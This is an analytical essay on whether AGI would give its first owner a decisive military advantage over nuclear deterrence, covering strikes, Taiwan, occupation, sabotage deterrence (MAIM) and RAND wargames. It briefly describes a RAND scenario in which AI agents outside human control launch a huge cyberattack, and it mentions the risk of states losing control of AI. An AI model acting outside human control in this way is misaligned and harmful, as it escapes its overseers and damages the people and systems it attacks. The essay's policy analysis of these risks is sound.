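The leader's decision depends on an estimate of π that nobody can check by trying the strike. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that people often overrate a technology when it is new and may later trust it too little. Suppose a leader believes that a strike has a 99% chance of success when the true figure is 60%. To justify the strike, the gain would have to be worth two-thirds of *D*, about 66 times what the leader thinks. An overcautious leader would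 instead leave a real advantage unused. Horowitz is writing about AI for specific tasks, but the problem would be at least as serious with an AGI that had no record in nuclear war.

Moral and political restraint might stop even a confident leader from ordering a disarming strike. Winter-Levy emphasises that such a strike would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. The accurate, low-yield warheads that Pimpale proposes might weaken the moral objection, but the leader would still risk retaliation if the strike failed.

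Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. His reasoning is persuasive, because a leader who expects to be attacked no longer has the option of peace.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give two reasons why a government's past restraint may not predict what it would do with decisive advantage. It has so far behaved well while other states could punish it, and they would no longer be able to. Its intentions could also change if new leaders took office or if the existing ones became more ambitious once domination was within reach.

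### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from its first atomic test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The government did not attack, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to its belief that the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear strike.

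The American nuclear monopoly did not bring political control either. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin. In negotiations in 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Soviet Union rejected the plan and built its own bomb.

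This precedent counts against Aschenbrenner's expectation that rivals will accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of its benefits. But Soviet leaders had good reason to think they could soon catch up. A government that was falling further behind every month might accept an offer that Stalin rejected.

Proponents reply that the American nuclear monopoly was too weak to test their claim, because the United States could not reliably have won a war against the Soviet Union and so lacked a decisive advantage. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, each with a yield of about 20 kilotons. Bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response.

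This is a strong reply, but the arsenal was small partly because the United States chose not to build it faster. A government determined to exploit the monopoly would have kept bomb production on a wartime footing. The episode is therefore poor evidence that overwhelming superiority would fail to give political control, though it is better evidence that a government may not seek such superiority. One participant in the forum discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* concludes that whether an advantage is decisive depends on its owner's values. A more ruthless government might have had a decisive advantage in 1948, when the United States did not.

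Proponents also argue that the leader would not have to attack. Schelling wrote that violence works best "when it is threatened and not used", and gave the example of Denmark, which submitted to Germany in the Second World War and was left almost unharmed. Pimpale thinks that a state able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even if it never fired a weapon.

But a leader that revealed its capability would help its rival counter it. The rival would also have to believe that complying would spare it from harm. A nuclear power that surrendered its weapons would have no protection if the leader later demanded more, and Patell and Guest's two problems make any promise of restraint hard to believe. The leader could more easily use threats to win a particular dispute than to make a rival permanently defenceless.

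### Who is exposed if deterrence holds

LawAI reasons that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". This argument holds for the nuclear powers, but more than 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. In a war with AGI's first owner, they would still be in Fearon's wrestling match, against a much stronger opponent than before.

Some states without nuclear weapons have a nuclear-armed ally, but the ally would have to risk nuclear war on their behalf, and it may care less about their territory than about its own. Others could try to build a bomb, but that would take years and might provoke the attack they feared.

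Nuclear powers are also vulnerable when something less than their survival is at stake. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory from another nuclear power, depending on how much each cared about it. He considers this nothing new compared with the nuclear revolution, though it would matter a great deal to the people living there.

Taiwan is the hardest case. It has no nuclear weapons, China claims it, and the United States might defend it. Both powers care about it enough to risk a war, but neither needs it to survive. If China had AGI first and disabled the American forces in the region, Washington would have to accept the loss or raise the risk of nuclear war. If the United States had AGI first and defeated an invasion within days, Beijing would face the same choice.

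A crushing conventional victory could therefore make nuclear war more likely. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that in simulations with AI models, leaders tended to use nuclear weapons when they faced losing a war, rather than losing their state. Tabletop exercises showed a similar pattern. The strikes were usually limited, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Such exercises are weak evidence about real leaders, but the results fit the logic of the auction, since a side that has lost the conventional battle has little else to bid.

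AI also makes Taiwan more valuable because, as Rendall and colleagues note, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. If governments came to believe that computing power decided which country led the world, China and the United States might each accept more risk over the island than they would today. Better damage limitation would make the United States willing to accept still more. Taiwan is thus the place where AGI is most likely to change the outcome without ending nuclear deterrence, and where each side could most easily misjudge how much risk the other would accept.

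### Winning battles and governing

Even if AGI's first owner defeated a country completely, it would still have to get the population to do what it wanted. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but, as Winter-Levy points out, lost both wars. Weisiger writes that its failure to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq was not due to a lack of military capacity. He expects AGI to make political control harder in one respect, because people would probably resist more fiercely if they suspected that a message was the occupier's AI propaganda.

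Schelling's distinction helps explain these failures. He wrote that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. An army can expel people or destroy a factory by force alone, but a government needs officials, police and engineers who come to work. The United States did remake Japan after 1945, but the Japanese government had surrendered and its officials carried out the occupiers' orders.

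Proponents can object that the leader may only want to stop rivals from developing stronger technology, not to govern anyone. It could bomb their chip factories and power stations without the inhabitants' help, so Afghanistan is a poor comparison. But for as long as it wanted to stay ahead, it would have to watch for hidden laboratories and attack each one it found.

Automation could also make occupation easier. The United States left Vietnam and Afghanistan partly because it was unwilling to lose more lives and spend more money on the wars. An army of robots would prevent most of the occupier's casualties. The security officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that AI might normalise "riskless warfare", and that governments could use it for pervasive surveillance and to suppress dissent.

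Occupying a large country would still take a huge force. By an old rule of thumb, an occupier needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 800,000 for a country of 40 million. The upper end of Denain and Rivière's more cautious forecast for 2030 is 3 million humanoid robots a year worldwide. If robots replaced people one for one, making 800,000 at that rate would take about three months. Occupying China, with 1.4 billion people, would take 28 million robots, or more than nine years' production. Good surveillance might reduce these numbers a great deal, because much of an occupier's work is finding the few people who are fighting it.

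Robots could reduce the collaboration that an occupier needs. If they could run the mines, the power stations and the police, the occupier could take what it wanted by force and ignore the inhabitants' wishes. Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan are therefore good evidence about an army that uses AGI to fight but still depends on people to govern, and much weaker evidence about a fully automated occupation. A state probably couldn't fully automate an occupation until years after it first had AGI, and even then it couldn't safely occupy a nuclear power without disarming it.

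### Economic and informational coercion

AGI's first owner might try to get its way without using its armed forces. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy accepted that new forms of competition could bypass nuclear weapons. But he called the record of states that have tried to coerce nuclear powers with sanctions, cyberattacks or information campaigns "extremely mixed", and thought even that was generous. Fearon argues that a nuclear power can respond to any kind of threat by creating a risk of nuclear war if the matter is important enough.

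That reply is more convincing against a single, drastic demand than against pressure that builds slowly. A leader that controlled the best AI could offer new medicines or cheap energy technology to countries that cooperated and withhold them from those that opposed it. Its rival's allies might leave one by one, and no government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a neighbour's trade agreement.

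The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. These weapons had protected it from invasion but could not save its economy or keep its republics from leaving. Its rivals gained enormously, although they had not planned the collapse and did not control what followed. An AI-driven boom might put a similar strain on a rival left out of it, but this would take years, and the leading state could not count on a friendlier government emerging.

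Persuasion could work faster if AI were good enough at it. Fearon says that an AGI able to make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted would have godlike power, but he considers this fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead. Weisiger also doubts that any message could convince people to act against their core interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues that found AI systems more persuasive than human experts, so AI's influence on public opinion may be greater than Fearon and Weisiger expected when they wrote in 2025. But changing someone's mind in a conversation is much easier than persuading a government to give up its independence, especially if that government can censor foreign AI and use its own AI to argue back. A divided society might be less able to resist its rivals but would also be harder for them to control.

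## What follows if leaders believe in decisive advantage

Governments have to decide how to respond to AGI before anyone knows whether it would give decisive advantage. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it would not, because nuclear deterrence would survive. In the next chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that what leaders think AGI could do matters more for peace than what it could really do.

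### How a mistaken belief could cause a war

Mueller writes that an AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force and they decided that force was worth the risk. He considers the most relevant danger to be preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival to stop it from becoming more powerful. The attacker could fire missiles at data centres, hack into AI models, sabotage power stations or assassinate researchers.

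Suppose a government expects a rival to have AGI soon and considers domination by that rival as bad as nuclear war. An attack on the rival's data centres has a 40% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. The government will act on its own estimate of the danger, even if that estimate is wrong. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival's AGI would bring domination, the attack seems to remove 20 percentage points of risk and add 10. If it puts that chance at 5%, the attack removes only 2 points and still adds 10.

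A mistaken belief could also make nuclear forces more dangerous even if no one attacks. A state that expects a rival to be able to find its missile launchers soon may build more missiles, or plan to launch them on warning, which would leave it only minutes to recognise a false alarm. States may react to a threat before it exists, as Russia's development of the Poseidon torpedo suggests.

Fear of a rival's new weapon does not always lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Mueller points out that wars between states are rare, and that major wars are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is so obvious. But he also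 cites Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

There is little sign yet that the American or Chinese government feels this way. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI well matters as much as having the best model. But The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the idea of a permanent first-mover advantage has already prompted calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" and for military preemption.

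Public debate could alarm a rival. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* called on the United States to prepare drills for responding to China's AI development. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented this recommendation as a proposal to consider bombing Chinese data centres. Chinese officials might not be sure whether the United States was only preparing drills or had decided to attack.

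### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn the expectation of sabotage into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. They reason that no state would bid for dominance if it knew that others would sabotage the attempt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a series of increasingly drastic actions a state could take against a rival's AI projects. The state would begin with espionage, then secretly interfere with training runs, for example by bribing or blackmailing an employee to tamper with the data. It would then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, followed by missile strikes on data centres. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

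To keep such conflicts limited, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They advise against burying data centres for protection. Burying them could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and lead rivals to suspect that the owner was preparing a bid for dominance.

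Part of the case for MAIM depends on premises that Fearon rejects. If AGI could not overcome nuclear deterrence, a nuclear power would have much less reason to risk war over a rival's data centre. But Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the rival might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, and this argument does not depend on those premises.

Mazarr, who also works at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would therefore watch the other with growing suspicion, and a misreading could start a war. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because it requires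 both sides to be ready to strike first.

These objections are strong against missile strikes but weaker against covert sabotage, which might need to disrupt only one important training run. Because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, the victim might not realise it had been attacked. But an attack that nobody notices only delays the project. To deter the rival from trying again, the saboteur has to convince it that the sabotage can be repeated, which gives the rival a reason to improve its security.

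A state also could not easily prevent sabotage by threatening to respond in kind, because, as Mueller notes, the side losing the AI race might gladly accept an exchange that damaged both countries' AI industries. Data centres have already been attacked; Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's in March 2026 (Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*).

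### Resilience instead of a race

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three strategies. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack would achieve little, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that it has nothing to fear. These strategies can conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable because this reassures rivals, but a state that leaves them vulnerable cannot also protect them fully. Mueller favours measures that fit all three strategies, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack.

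He also advises the leading government not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. This advice is hard to follow in the United States, where AI companies shape public expectations more than the government does and can attract investment with big promises.

In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller turned the case for resilience into a proposed national strategy. "AGI Rideout" calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

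This strategy is attractive because the United States can adopt it without first settling the argument about decisive advantage. If the critics are right, the country will have spent some money on protection it needed less than it feared. If the proponents are right, it will have started early on countermeasures, which matters most when a rival's new capability is hidden software. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also treats resilience as a central part of competing in AI.

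Countermeasures may fail if the rival's AI is far better, so Mazarr combines resilience with enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. His proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", also includes better intelligence about foreign AI and formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Some defences, such as a missile shield, could also alarm a rival.

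Fearon concludes that there is less reason to take costly or extreme measures for fear that China will get AGI first. He is more worried that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which might give China and the United States a reason to cooperate. Weisiger expects preventive war over AGI to be unlikely if policymakers accept his analysis, and thinks military AI will be destabilising only if they believe inflated claims about it. But policymakers on both sides would have to accept his analysis, which is a demanding condition. An American president who agreed with Fearon might still face a Chinese leader who agreed with Aschenbrenner.

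### Goldstein and Salib's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the race matters less than nuclear deterrence. They reason that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and that if it fails, the world becomes very dangerous regardless of who wins.

In the first case, they accept that losing the race would harm the United States. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would lose its power to police the world, and the winner might start more proxy wars, confident of winning them.

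In the second case, countries that feared for their deterrent might take desperate measures. They could let more people order a launch, or build their own version of the Soviet "dead hand", perhaps one that would fire unless it regularly received a coded signal. A weak state could hide a large stockpile of bombs at home and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting them all off at once. No missile defence could stop this, because the bombs would not have to leave the country.

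Even a small chance of error in such a system would add up over time. A dead hand with a 0.5% chance each year of firing by mistake would have about a 10% chance of doing so within 20 years. Leaders might build one merely because they believed deterrence was about to fail, so the world could face the dangers of the second case even though deterrence was still sound.

The dilemma is a good argument for protecting deterrence, but it does not show that winning the race is unimportant. If deterrence failed, everyone would be in danger, but a state would still much rather be able to disarm its rivals than have a rival able to disarm it. A government that expects deterrence to fail could therefore see a reason to race harder.

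### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while states cannot tell how close their rivals are to building it. In her chapter, she applies the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons, because states can count a rival's missiles but AI has no equivalent. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than a long period of uncertainty, if governments can follow each other's progress through test results and how much computing power they use. AGI might then help them predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

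Kreps's historical example is 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But those crises came after the atomic bomb arrived. AGI's arrival might not end the uncertainty either, since China could not learn from a high score on a public test whether an American model could find its submarines. Speed would also leave less time for countermeasures. Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and a close race would make hiding more tempting.

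Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in the same volume, arguing that competition makes developers careless. In 2023 companies sometimes held new models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks with them. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail. Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed.

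Paul Bracken, a Yale professor emeritus, thinks the problem is more basic than anyone's beliefs or strategy. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) predicts that the world will become intrinsically more dangerous over the next 15 years, partly because AI will inevitably affect nuclear forces. He thinks AI can already combine data from phones, cameras, drones and satellites to track moving targets, including submarines and mobile missiles. He compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which learn a customer's habits so well that they can detect when a teenager is driving.

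The comparison makes tracking missiles look too easy, because a driver installs the app willingly in return for a discount, while a missile crew tries to hide. The evidence on submarines and mobile launchers also does not support such a confident claim. But Bracken does not think the first mover would dominate, because rivals soon copy or counter any advantage. If he is right, persuading leaders that decisive advantage is a myth would not be enough to keep the peace, because they would still have good reason to worry about their missiles.

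### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has tried to learn how officials might behave by running role-playing exercises. In the format Predd and colleagues describe, 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, spend two hours on an invented crisis, usually playing the president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss what the crisis means, receive new information, and recommend a response to the president.

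RAND ran Two Moonshots, the scenario most relevant to decisive advantage, six times. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion project to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for government support.

Predd and colleagues report that players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Players' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried more about AI's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly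 whether any first-mover advantage would last.

RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times, and it shows a risk of covert sabotage. The players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin and learned only later that AI agents outside human control had caused it. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that noticed sabotage of its own AI project might also struggle to choose a response if it didn't know who was responsible.

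Girven, also of RAND, says these exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict events. They are good at showing what information participants ask for and which plans participants lack. They are weaker evidence that believing in a first-mover advantage causes aggressive choices, because people who already distrust China may be more likely both to hold that belief and to recommend tough action. Researchers could test whether the belief has this effect by giving randomly chosen groups different intelligence reports about the advantage. The players also know that nobody will die, and no Chinese team responds to their decisions.

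More runs would help with some of these problems. RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, about an AI-designed virus, involved 119 people in ten runs, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. For now, the finding about first-mover advantage is best read as support for Mueller's argument that beliefs matter, and not as a measure of how much they matter.

### Whether a small risk justifies racing

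Racing may still be necessary even if decisive advantage is unlikely. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and total defeat would be far worse than a fire. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the free world's survival is at stake. If there is even a small chance he is right, a government might reasonably make large sacrifices to avoid coming second.

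But racing also carries small risks of disaster, including war and loss of control over AI. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first, racing would reduce that to 30%, and a disaster caused by the race would be as bad as total defeat. The table shows how much extra risk of such a disaster would be worth accepting. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that AGI gives decisive advantage | Risk of defeat without racing | Risk of defeat with racing | Extra risk of disaster worth accepting |
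|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.6% | Up to 0.4 points |
| 10% | 5% | 3% | Up to 2 points |
| 50% | 25% | 15% | Up to 10 points |

A 2% chance of decisive advantage therefore justifies some effort but little risk. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. On these assumptions, accepting such a risk would make sense only if decisive advantage was more likely than not. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues note that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

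Countermeasures are another form of insurance. If they halved the chance that a rival's AGI could defeat the country, the risk in the first row would fall from 1% to 0.5%, slightly lower than racing would achieve. A government could do both, and it might want a lead in AI for other reasons, such as economic growth or an advantage in conventional war.

The table favors racing in one respect, because it assumes that the rival does not speed up in response. If both sides raced, each might still have a 50% chance of coming first, and both would have accepted the extra danger without improving their chances.
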